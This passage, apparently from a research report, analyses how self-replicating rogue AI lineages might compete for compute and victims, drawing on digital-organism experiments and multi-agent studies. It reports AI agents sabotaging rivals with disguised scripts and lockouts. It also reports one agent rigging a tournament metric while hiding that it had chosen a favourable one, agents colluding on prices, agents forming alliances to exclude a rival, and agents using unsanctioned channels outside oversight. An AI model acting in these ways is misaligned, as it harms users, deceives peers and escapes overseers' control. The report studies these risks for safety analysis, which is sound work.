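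Copying would also speed up recovery. LockBit needed almost two years to return to fourth place after the police operation. A lineage cut from 1,000 instances to 10 could regain its size in less than seven weeks if it could double every week without running short of resources.

Fear of prison may affect what human criminals do. Panin was sentenced to nine and a half years and Bendelladj to 15. After LockBit returned, the share of its victims who were in the United States fell from over half to 21%, which Check Point thinks may be an attempt to avoid American police. An agent can't go to prison, so arrest is the threat it would escape most completely, but the company that supplies its model could still stop many copies at once by banning them.

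Enforcement against the largest lineage could therefore work better than it has against ransomware groups, because shutting down an instance leaves no experienced affiliate to join a competitor. But the victims and GPUs it was using would still be available to other lineages. If police removed every instance of lineage 1 in the example, lineage 2 would grow from almost none to 800 instances, and the total would fall by only a fifth.

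## Digital organisms competing for processor time

Digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer. They need processor time to make copies, and the experimenter decides how much there is. Researchers can rerun this competition under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the ransomware market to see which group would have led it without the police operation against LockBit. Digital organisms can't plan or bargain, so they are a poor guide to what an AI agent would choose to do. But they have no operators, so they are better evidence than Mirai of how scarcity affects self-copying software that nobody directs.

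In an early attempt in 1989, Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory stocked a simulated computer with programs in the language of Core War, a game in which players write code to crash an opponent's code. According to Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, the programs overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves, and the populations died out very quickly.

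### Parasites and hosts in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built a system called Tierra, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), that gave each program a block of memory no other program could write to. The memory usually had room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra started with one program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. Programs took turns receiving a short slice of processor time. Once about 375 programs had filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Tierra also flipped bits at random, so some copies were mutants.

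One such flip caused a program to miscalculate its own length as 45 instructions. Its offspring lacked the code for copying, but programs could read and run each other's code, so the offspring reproduced as parasites by running the copying code of neighbouring programs, their hosts. The parasites had an advantage when conditions favoured small programs, but they couldn't replace the hosts because, when hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach and died. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations continued to rise and fall in cycles.

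More strategies followed, none of which Ray had designed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. "Hyper-parasites" appeared next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code didn't return control, so the parasite's processor went on copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, and some of their successors shrank to 61 instructions by relying on neighbours of the same kind to pass control along. Cheaters of only 27 instructions then settled between these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

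The malicious agent that recruits other AI agents into its mining operation uses roughly the same method as the hyper-parasite. If a rogue lineage depended on a rival's machines, as the first parasites depended on their hosts' code, it couldn't eliminate that rival without losing those machines.

Ray also turned mutation off and set pairs of self-sufficient programs against each other, much as Gause had done with *Paramecium*. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a small repeating cycle. A 93-instruction program lost to the 79-instruction one, but only after Tierra had executed about 6 million instructions. An 89-instruction program that needed about 40% more instructions than normal to copy itself died out in under a million. Programs therefore eliminated clearly inefficient rivals quickly but near equals slowly or not at all, as in the theory of competing viruses.

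In another trial, Ray started with 20 sizes of self-sufficient program. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest remained. In an equally long trial with the 45-instruction parasite present, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. This resembles Paine's result with the starfish, though it is a single comparison.

### One type or several in Avida

Avida, a 1993 system inspired by Tierra, gives the experimenter more control over what programs compete for. Every program gets a base amount of processor time. It gets more, and so reproduces sooner, if it performs logic functions on numbers the system supplies.

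Chow (2005), in *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, ran 50 populations in which the rewards for these functions never ran out, so the programs competed only for the 3,000 places in the population. The fastest to reproduce had the advantage. A fitter mutant would spread through the population until a still fitter one replaced it, so each population usually had one dominant type.

The count of types is partly circular, because Chow set the threshold for a second type so that 75% of these populations would count as having only one. Family trees are better evidence. In one population with very abundant resources, all the survivors descended from a program that lived in the last eighth of the run. Earlier branches had died out, as they would after repeated selective sweeps.

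The outcome changes when there are several resources and each can run short. Chow, Wilke and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* with nine logic functions, each drawing on its own resource. The more programs performed a function, the less each got from it. The researchers varied the inflow of resources from 0.1 to 100,000 units per time step and ran 25 populations at each rate. They kept every population at 3,000 programs and mixed it thoroughly, so no type could survive by living apart from the others.

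Diversity was highest at intermediate supply, with populations ending with about 3.5 types on average at an inflow of 10 units. At 0.1 units the average was close to one, because the rewards were too small to make performing the functions worthwhile. At the highest inflow, the simplest functions could support the whole population, so a single fast-growing specialist dominated. At intermediate supply, a rare type had an advantage because few others were using its resources. In one community of six types, each used more of at least one resource than any other type did, and each could grow again from small numbers.

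No population supported more than six types on the nine resources, partly because several types would use the same resource when the function was easy to perform. The pattern is also in doubt at low inflow. In a later model, *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, the number of types is close to one at high inflow but doesn't fall at low inflow.

Both studies therefore find a single type when income is plentiful. This resembles the high case in the earlier estimates, where rogue agents run out of hardware before they run out of income. They would have little reason to look for new kinds of victim, and the lineage that captured GPUs fastest would probably dominate. In the low and middle cases, where income runs out first, lineages with different victims would be more likely to coexist.

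Chow and colleagues held the total number of programs at 3,000, so their experiment can't show whether coexistence leads to more programs overall. They did find that the diverse populations, at intermediate inflows, used all or nearly all of the nine resources, while populations at either extreme used fewer. If the resources were groups of fraud victims, coexisting lineages would reach groups that a single lineage left alone.

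Language models can already do more than these programs. Chow started one population with a program that used all nine resources, and the population split into four types that shared no resources. Specialists gained by dropping functions, since each function takes processor time. An AI agent gives up almost nothing by switching languages, so any division of victims among such agents would probably be less stable than the division of resources in Avida.

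### Language models that train their own offspring

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes digital organisms that, unlike the programs in Tierra and Avida, contain a language model. Each organism begins as a genome, a string of text that serves as both a program and training data. When the system runs the genome, it builds a small language model and trains it to write out the genome from memory. The system then prompts the model with "Let there be life!" and records its output, one byte at a time, as the offspring's genome, which it runs in the same way.

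Mutations arise because the model samples each byte from its learned probabilities, so it occasionally outputs a wrong one. A sandbox cuts the organisms off from the network and from each other's files, so an offspring can't simply copy its parent's model.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. For the main experiment, Hintze wanted a worse replicator with more room for improvement. The ancestor for that experiment had a model with about 27,000 parameters, and the model's training settings came from 48 lines of text that could change without breaking the program. About 5.5% of this ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

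A population of 100 organisms descended from this ancestor then competed for places. In each generation, every organism received a budget of 40 TFLOP (trillion arithmetic operations). It paid for its own training first and spent the rest on offspring, whose number was

k = max(0, ⌊(B − C)/R⌋)

B is the compute budget, C is the compute used in training, and R is the compute needed for one offspring, which Hintze set at 1 TFLOP. The half-brackets mean rounding down. The ancestor used 15.6 TFLOP in training, which left 24.4 TFLOP, enough for 24 offspring. The system drew the next generation of 100 at random from the pooled offspring of all the organisms. Offspring that couldn't develop still took up places.

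Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. All 88 organisms that could still reproduce in the last generation descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations. Each mutation deleted a line break, which merged two settings into one line that the program couldn't read, so it skipped the line. The first mutation made the model wider, and the second raised its learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. The last column of the table is the budget divided by the number of exact copies.

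| Organism | Training cost (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies | Budget per exact copy (TFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 | 20 |
| With the first mutation (generation 2) | 18.5 | 21 | 12 | 3.3 |
| With both mutations (generation 3) | 14.5 | 25 | 21 | 1.9 |

The first mutant took more resources to train than the ancestor and had fewer offspring, but it spread because far more of them worked. This refines Tilman's rule for rogue agents. An agent that needs few resources to run gains little if most of its copies fail, so the useful measure is the resources needed to produce each copy that can go on to reproduce.

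Chance may have helped these particular mutations. Only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce in generations 1 to 3, and a memory failure had destroyed the offspring of 39 organisms in the starting generation. With so few parents, a useful mutation can easily disappear by chance. A second run might well have ended with different mutations, even if copying improved as much.

### How a winner can destroy its own population

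In an earlier run, Hintze used the same ancestor and population size but chose parents by speed alone. An organism's chance of becoming a parent was inversely proportional to its training time, C, so halving C doubled the chance. One mutant had destroyed its settings and barely trained its model. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

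A single organism can take over this quickly when nothing limits its share. Suppose 99 organisms each need 15 TFLOP for training and a mutant needs 0.0015. The mutant's weight in the draw is then 10,000 times that of any other organism, so it would get 99% of the places on average. The fixed budget in the main experiment prevents this by limiting even an organism that spends nothing on training to 40 offspring. If the other 99 have 25 each, a sterile mutant would get fewer than two of the next 100 places on average, and the population would continue without it.

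Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for the spread of a trait that helps its carriers against rivals and then drives the whole population extinct. In Hintze's run, the speed rule rewarded the mutant before it was clear whether its offspring worked. By the time the offspring failed, no healthy competitors were left to replace them.

Something similar happened in Tierra without such a rule. Two long-running communities died soon after larger programs, of roughly 700 to 1,400 instructions, became dominant. The mutation rate hadn't fallen as programs grew, so long programs almost never copied themselves correctly. In at least one community, the last programs able to copy themselves had only sterile offspring.

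A rogue lineage might make the same mistake by spending all its income on capturing and renting GPUs, and nothing on finding new victims. It could outbid slower rivals for months and then be unable to pay. Rogue agents would still be unlikely to die out entirely, because the internet is not a single pool of 100 places. If the lineage failed, rivals on other hardware or in other markets would probably survive and move into the space it left.

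### Copies too exact to evolve

As Hintze points out, a lineage that copies its weights as a file can multiply but can't evolve, because perfect copies don't vary. Selection can also produce exact copying in a lineage that at first copies with errors.

To test this, Hintze built organisms that inherited their parent's weights directly. Each model wrote a program that copied the weights with small random changes, and the organisms competed at the simple task of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Organisms that could still reproduce improved from 50% correct to only 57–60% on average, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out as harmful changes built up.

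Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each of them, nearly every working organism had evolved to write the same two characters, "#0", in the line of code that changed the weights. The computer treated the rest of the line as a comment and ignored it. Exact copiers took over because none of their offspring carried a fatal new error. When Hintze ran 80 further populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, all of them died out.

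Lineages that copy themselves inexactly also gradually lose traits that selection doesn't preserve. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts that had no effect on its survival. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had changed, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. By contrast, a lineage that Hintze selected for skill at catching blocks evolved a perfect controller in 107 steps, after 1.25 hours on one GPU. A rogue lineage that copied itself inexactly might lose its original goals in the same way if those goals didn't help it spread. Exact copying would preserve the goals, but the lineage would adapt more slowly.

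That trade-off is weaker for agents that can change without altering their weights, because exact copying prevents only the weights from evolving. The small models in Anthropic's tests improved over five generations by reading notes from earlier instances, and agents like OpenClaw can edit the text files that define them. Hintze suggests that a model could also copy its weights and then train the copy on text that it inherits and varies, but didn't test this.

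Models could also reproduce by teaching, or training a new model on the parent's output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest real language models, after training it to write out a genome. The child learned to reproduce the genome almost perfectly but acquired much less of the parent's other knowledge. After two billion tokens of training, its margin over random guessing on seven benchmarks was about a third of the parent's. The training took two days on a rented H200 GPU and cost $100 to $200, or took three days on a consumer graphics card. Training a hundred better children, on ten billion tokens each, would take one consumer card about four and a half years.

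Larger models would take far more compute to teach, and small ones can't write the necessary program. Hintze asked 34 models to write a self-replicating genome. Five flagship models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters succeeded, and the smallest of the seven was 45 times the size of the Qwen model. For now, a capable rogue agent would have to copy its weights or rely on a company's model. But tiny models can already evolve with little compute, and Hintze warns that someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

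### Do strategies converge in Core War?

Hintze's organisms competed by copying themselves better and never attacked each other. In Core War, programs known as warriors compete by attacking each other in a shared circular memory, which typically has 8,000 cells. Each warrior gets an equal share of processor time and can overwrite any cell, including an opponent's code. A warrior dies when all its processes have reached an instruction that stops them.

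In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. In each round the system searched for a warrior that did well against the champions of earlier rounds, and the best one became the new champion. Each battle had one point available per warrior. These points were spread evenly over the length of the battle, and the warriors still alive at each moment split that moment's share, so killing an opponent early raised a warrior's score. In a battle of three, if one warrior died halfway through, it scored 0.5 and the two survivors scored 1.25 each.

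The researchers repeated the process 96 times from different human-written warriors, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that they hadn't trained on. Over successive rounds, champions from separate runs became more alike in which of these opponents they could beat, but their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence in behaviour was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds on the trend they fitted.

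If rogue lineages developed in this way, their niches would overlap more, which would push the competition coefficient α towards 1 and favour a single winner. The similarity would help defenders less, because a signature that recognised one lineage's code could miss another's. But Core War has no victims or income to divide, and champions from different runs never fought each other. The experiment measures how alike separately evolved fighters become, but it does not test whether they could coexist.

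If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, none of the three is best overall, and all of them may coexist. Such cycles were common among champions when each had trained only against its predecessor. Training against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%. AI agents that kept records of past rivals might likewise find strategies that worked against most of them, which would make this kind of coexistence rarer.

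A warrior evolved to beat one opponent tends to lose to most others. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of the human-written ones, but on average each could beat or tie only 27.9%. A rogue lineage that had adapted to a single competitor could be just as vulnerable to a new one.

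## AI agents contending for one server, one market or one fixed capacity

Warriors in Core War attack each other because the game offers no other way to win. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents doing ordinary programming work also attacked each other, although nobody had told them to. This experiment and several others in the paper provide more direct evidence of how AI agents treat rivals than malware does.

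### Three agents and one server

Each episode used three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth virtual machine, the server, held a program written in Python. Anthropic told one instance to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. All three had full administrator rights on the server, so each could undo the others' work or shut them out. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

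Instances of every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's or as a routine health monitor. Some of this code copied itself. The Claude instances came up with these methods while trying to finish a programming job, whereas people designed the similar ones used by Mirai and the cloud miners.

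The three instances ran on identical weights, so the conflict came entirely from their tasks. Two rogue lineages built on the same downloaded model could presumably fight just as hard if their goals were incompatible.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth outcome was that the episode never settled. Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post from Hyrax, which sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

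The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic's count of truces includes some episodes in which one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic also warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force sooner.

These agents had already won by force and didn't need a truce, so it's unclear why they gave up their advantage. In a LessWrong post that links to the study and shares its title, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a user asks whether the cooperation emerged on its own or Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If it came from training, rogue agents built on other models might not restore a rival's access.

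The shares also don't indicate how often such fights would start. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers supplied both the contradictory tasks and the administrator rights. Anthropic says that behaviour in real-world use inspired the experiment but doesn't describe the case. Rogue agents could run into similar conflicts without anyone arranging them, because an agent that breaks into a server often gains administrator rights there, and a second agent that breaks in may gain them too.

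### When the losers agree to lose

Agents that reached a truce usually did so through notes in the program's change history or in text files. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. Rogue agents could do the same, except that they have no responsible human to ask, so they would have to settle the conflict themselves.

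In several episodes, Mythos 5 instances did that by holding a tournament. They agreed to compare the program's performance in the three languages and keep the winner. In one case, the Rust agent proposed the contest after noting in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. It considered which measurements would look neutral to the others while still favouring Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and handed over the code.

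The server ended up with one version of the program in place and the other two gone, as it would have after a fight. An agreement can therefore produce the same result as competitive exclusion, but faster and with less damage. This means rivalry might not keep rogue agents weak, because two lineages could stop fighting over a server without sharing it. An agreement might also make the agents harder to find, since a fight leaves crashed services and malicious scripts that the server's owner may notice.

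The losing agents had little reason to resist. Two of the three users did not get the program they had asked for, but the agents kept running at Anthropic's expense. A rogue lineage that gave up a GPU server would lose something it needed to keep running, so it would have more reason to question criteria that favoured its opponent, or to break its promise after losing. A lineage with hundreds of servers could lose one in a fair contest and keep running, so tournaments over single machines seem more plausible than a tournament over a whole market.

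Other tests in the study give mixed evidence on whether agents could rely on such promises. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same moment. Copies of one model might likewise all break a truce at once.

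Newer models were better at noticing lies. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as that rate rose, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The agent could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, but a rogue agent might have no second source to check a rival's claim that it had left a server.

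### Price-fixing and an alliance over cheap GPUs

Agents that sell the same product can avoid costly competition by fixing prices. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which they all bought at the same cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut each other until the price barely covers their costs.

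When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone, and offered to coordinate which niches each of them would serve. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers who compete all the way down to cost also end up charging the same price. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above cost the price stays.

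Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found collusion less often. Three agents sold a product over ten rounds and could send each other public messages. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the prompt also gave the agents a patient, reward-seeking character. Five runs per version are too few to show which instructions matter, but collusion in only four of the fifteen runs suggests that it is far from automatic.

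Collusion on price would matter most for rogue agents that sell honest work. In the earlier freelance example, a fall in the average price from $583 to $363 wiped out the agent's profit, so keeping the price up could determine whether such an agent can pay for more copies of itself. But Anthropic's markets had at most eight sellers, whereas a freelance marketplace has many thousands, any of whom could undercut the group. Fraud victims don't compare prices, so fraud agents would gain more from dividing up the victims, as the agent in the pricing game proposed to divide the niches.

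Agents can also form alliances over compute. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, agents A, B and C each had a ten-hour job to run on a single GPU, with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Only 20 hours were available at a low price, after which the price rose fivefold to more than the agents could afford. They queued in the order A, B, C, and an agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front.

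In four of six runs, A used this power to help C, and it never helped B. In some messages A described C as an ally, and in others it described the move as a way to disrupt competitors at no cost. C often helped A in return. When the move was free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheap hours and finish their jobs, while B could not finish. A fee of $80 per use made the alliance short-lived.

The rules encouraged this. B was already next in line, so moving it to the front would have changed nothing. The alliance also got more work done than taking turns would have, because shutting out one agent allowed the other two to finish. If all three had run their first stages in order, they would have used 18 of the cheap hours, and none could have afforded its second stage. Rogue agents that need a minimum amount of compute to make any money could face the same choice, and an alliance that drove out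 a competitor might then increase their combined harm.

### Crowding without attacks

In some contests, agents can't attack each other and can only compete for the same limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Requesting more often gives an agent an advantage over slower rivals until every agent does it.

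Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied crowding with a simpler game. In each round, seven agents chose whether to use a shared resource or hold back. The resource could serve C agents at once, where C ranged from one to six. If C or fewer agents tried to use it, each of those agents gained a point and each of the others lost one. If more than C tried, the resource overloaded and the scoring reversed.

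Each agent had a very small language model, with 124 to 410 million parameters, that read the recent levels of demand and forecast the next. Johnson's program used the forecast to calculate f, the probability that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Here p is the agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with a p of 1 follows the forecast, and an agent with a p of 0 does the opposite. If the forecast gives a 20% chance that there will be room, the first agent tries 20% of the time and the second tries 80%. In the more sophisticated versions of the game, agents changed p in response to their results. In the most sophisticated one, they also joined what Johnson calls tribes, which are groups of agents with similar dispositions. Seven agents typically split into two opposed groups of three and one loner.

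The result depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, C/N. When this ratio was below about 0.5, the system overloaded least often with agents that ignored forecasts and used the resource at random with probability C/N. Above 0.5, diverse agents that learned did best and almost never caused an overload. Group size explains the change, because three agents that act together fit within a capacity of four but overload a capacity of two.

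Grouping itself helped only when capacity was scarce, by stopping all the agents from crowding in together. In a version with 15 agents, it reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when capacity was six and increased it by about nine points when capacity was ten.

At a capacity of one, language-model agents that formed groups overloaded the system 91.5% of the time. Seven agents choosing at random with probability 1/7 would overload it only 26% of the time. The comparison favours the random agents, because their probability depends on the capacity and the number of agents, and Johnson never told the language-model agents either number.

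Johnson also reports that agents that followed the forecast won 84.2% of rounds at this capacity, and concludes that some individuals profit while the system fails. But the system had room in only 8.5% of rounds, so nearly all of these wins must have come from staying away while others caused an overload. A rogue agent earns nothing by staying away from a server, so the result doesn't show that a few agents could capture a scarce resource.

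Larger models did no better in a similar game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four commercial models sharing a system with a capacity of one or two, and each model was told the group size and the capacity. Smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%. If each model had chosen at random, using the system with probability equal to capacity divided by group size, the overload rate would have been 26% to 31%, depending on the version of the game. The comparison between model sizes was not fully controlled, and all of these models were old by late 2026.

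The scoring, rather than poor reasoning, caused part of the overload. With three players and a capacity of one, an agent wins by trying when both others hold back, or by holding back when both others try. If the others each try half the time, a player who wants only points does equally well either way. If all three try half the time, they overload the system in 50% of rounds. The same calculation for four players and a capacity of two gives about 57%. The smaller models did about as badly as selfish players choosing at random would, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

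### Capacity that agents leave unused

Crowding can also leave part of a resource idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server B could process two jobs per round throughout. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered and could process six jobs per round, but the status report ran two rounds late, so it still listed Server A as unavailable.

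The agents first had to discover that A was working again. In one test, the researchers fixed the events of the first two rounds and let 12 agents choose in the third. Without a description of how A might recover, the agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions. With a 69-word description and a more detailed status report, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A 99% of the time and GPT-6 Luna chose it 58% of the time. Luna's groups finished more jobs, an average of 7.5 against 6.1 for Haiku's, because some agents kept using B.

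The researchers then tested what happens after a discovery. They showed nine remaining agents a record that A had just completed a job, with one round left before the deadline. If m agents chose A and b chose B, the number of completed jobs was

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Nine agents would complete eight jobs if seven chose A and two chose B, but six if they all chose A and left B idle. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and completed 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 0.74, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

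If the other eight agents chose A, the ninth was certain to succeed by choosing B but had only a two-in-three chance by choosing A. But the agents tended to reach the same answer because they had all received identical text and couldn't see each other's choices. Johnson's game shows a different problem, since its agents overloaded a scarce resource even though they had different models and dispositions.

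Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the number of completed jobs to 7.25 for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol completed 5.1 jobs and Gemini 5.5. Haiku continued to choose A every time. When the researchers added a rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and everyone else to A, Haiku and Sol followed it and completed about 7.5 jobs.

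The loss also depended on how scarce capacity was. The agents lost nothing by choosing A together when only six jobs remained or when they had a second round to try again. A rogue lineage could therefore make this mistake without loss if it had plenty of time, but not if its rented servers were about to expire.

A lineage of identical instances might concentrate on the best-known servers or victims in the same way, which would keep it below its carrying capacity and leave resources for a competitor. In the two-server game, a rival with two instances could use B every round without meeting any of the nine agents at A. The similarity of the first lineage's instances could therefore help a competitor survive, even one that was worse at everything else. The first lineage could use the remaining resources itself by assigning a target to each instance, as the rule did. Two rival lineages would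 have to agree on such an assignment, and both would try to get the larger server.

Anthropic found the same tendency in more open-ended work. In one project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their separate copies of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects rogue agents to be less alike than these because their histories would be more varied.

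Communication can help agents spread out if their task gives them a reason to. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, share their findings on a forum and review each other's work. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone in assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the assigned parts, and the two methods were about equally efficient inside them. The group's advantage came largely from choosing where to look. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaws.

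The two searches had only 12 flaws in common. If two rogue lineages searched as differently as these groups did, each could enter many machines that the other couldn't, so they would compete less for servers. Lineages that run the same model and use the same methods would probably find more of the same flaws.

Newer models also avoided conflict by working separately. In groups of up to 80, agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 proposals to change the shared code, but few were accepted because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high acceptance rate. Working on separate files is a simple form of niche separation, and the agents adopted it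 without anyone assigning the files.

### When overuse is the selfish choice

Agents can also overuse a resource because it pays them to, even if they are nothing alike. In Huang and colleagues' server experiment, five agents that generated images, text, video, code and speech shared a server with 20 TFLOPS of computing power (a TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second). In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8. If the total stayed within 20, each got what it had requested. If the total was higher, each agent received

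request × (20 / total requested)²

Suppose all five agents request 4 and get 4. If one raises its request to 8, the total becomes 24, and that agent gets 5.6 while the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2, but an agent that alone cut its request to 4 would get 1.2. Under this formula, an agent that cares only about its own share always does best by requesting the maximum.

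The researchers tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to put their own work first, another to put staying within capacity first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third worked better than the first, but none stopped the overuse. After each round the agents saw how much the server had cut their shares, yet some refused to request less and relied on others to do so. Instructions alone may therefore not be enough when the rules reward overuse. Rogue agents would have even less reason to hold back, because nobody would be telling them to protect the server.

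### Assigned goals and unpaid bills

None of these experiments shows that agents have a drive of their own to compete. Anthropic assigned the three migration tasks, and the other researchers told agents to maximise points, profits or completed work. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents shut down competitors to free scarce memory, but the prompt had set up the rivalry. The Mythos 5 agents that conceded their tournaments gave up the contested server when a measurement went against them, which is some evidence against such a drive.

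In the migration experiment, the agents chose their own methods, and nobody instructed them to lock out a rival or disguise their code. Rogue agents might therefore fight without any urge to dominate. Two agents still pursuing goals that people once gave them could come into conflict if both goals required the same server.

A more serious limitation is that no agent in these experiments had to earn its running costs. Agents stayed in Johnson's game however often they lost, so their number never fell towards the available capacity. Real scarcity would remove some of them. Unless new agents kept arriving, that could raise the ratio of capacity to agents above 0.5, the level at which sophisticated agents begin to do well.

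This could change if agents in the server experiment had to cover a running cost. Suppose each agent needs at least 3 TFLOPS to earn enough to continue, and agents that get less shut down one at a time. The table compares agents that all request the maximum with agents that share the server equally.

| Number of agents | Each gets if all request 8 | Each gets if they share equally |
|---|---|---|
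| 3 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

If all agents request the maximum, four can keep running, and they get 12.5 TFLOPS in total. If they share equally, six can keep running and use all 20 TFLOPS. If the agents that share belonged to one lineage and those that request the maximum were rivals, competition would reduce both the number of agents and the work they could do. In the Lotka-Volterra examples, by contrast, mild competition between two lineages left more agents running in total than either lineage would have had alone.

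The difference arises because this server loses capacity whenever agents request too much, while a GPU rental company that runs short can raise its price or turn customers away and keep every GPU busy. Rivalry would therefore limit rogue agents more on stolen machines that slow down or crash under load than on rented ones. If rivals on such a stolen machine agreed to request less, it could support two more agents, so they would have a reason to negotiate even if none could attack the others.

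## OpenAI's agents of 2026, which pooled their efforts

Between May and July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI found communication channels that the company had not intended, and used them mainly to help each other. This is the strongest real-world evidence that agents working outside their instructions may cooperate rather than compete.

### From a dormant wiki to Hugging Face

One group of agents had research tasks on the web. OpenAI meant them only to read pages, but they posted messages on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Other agents, in training or taking tests, left messages for each other on an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages.

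The DseWiki dates in the table come from Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). The other dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). These three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

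| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message on the internal board, asking for a missing file |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
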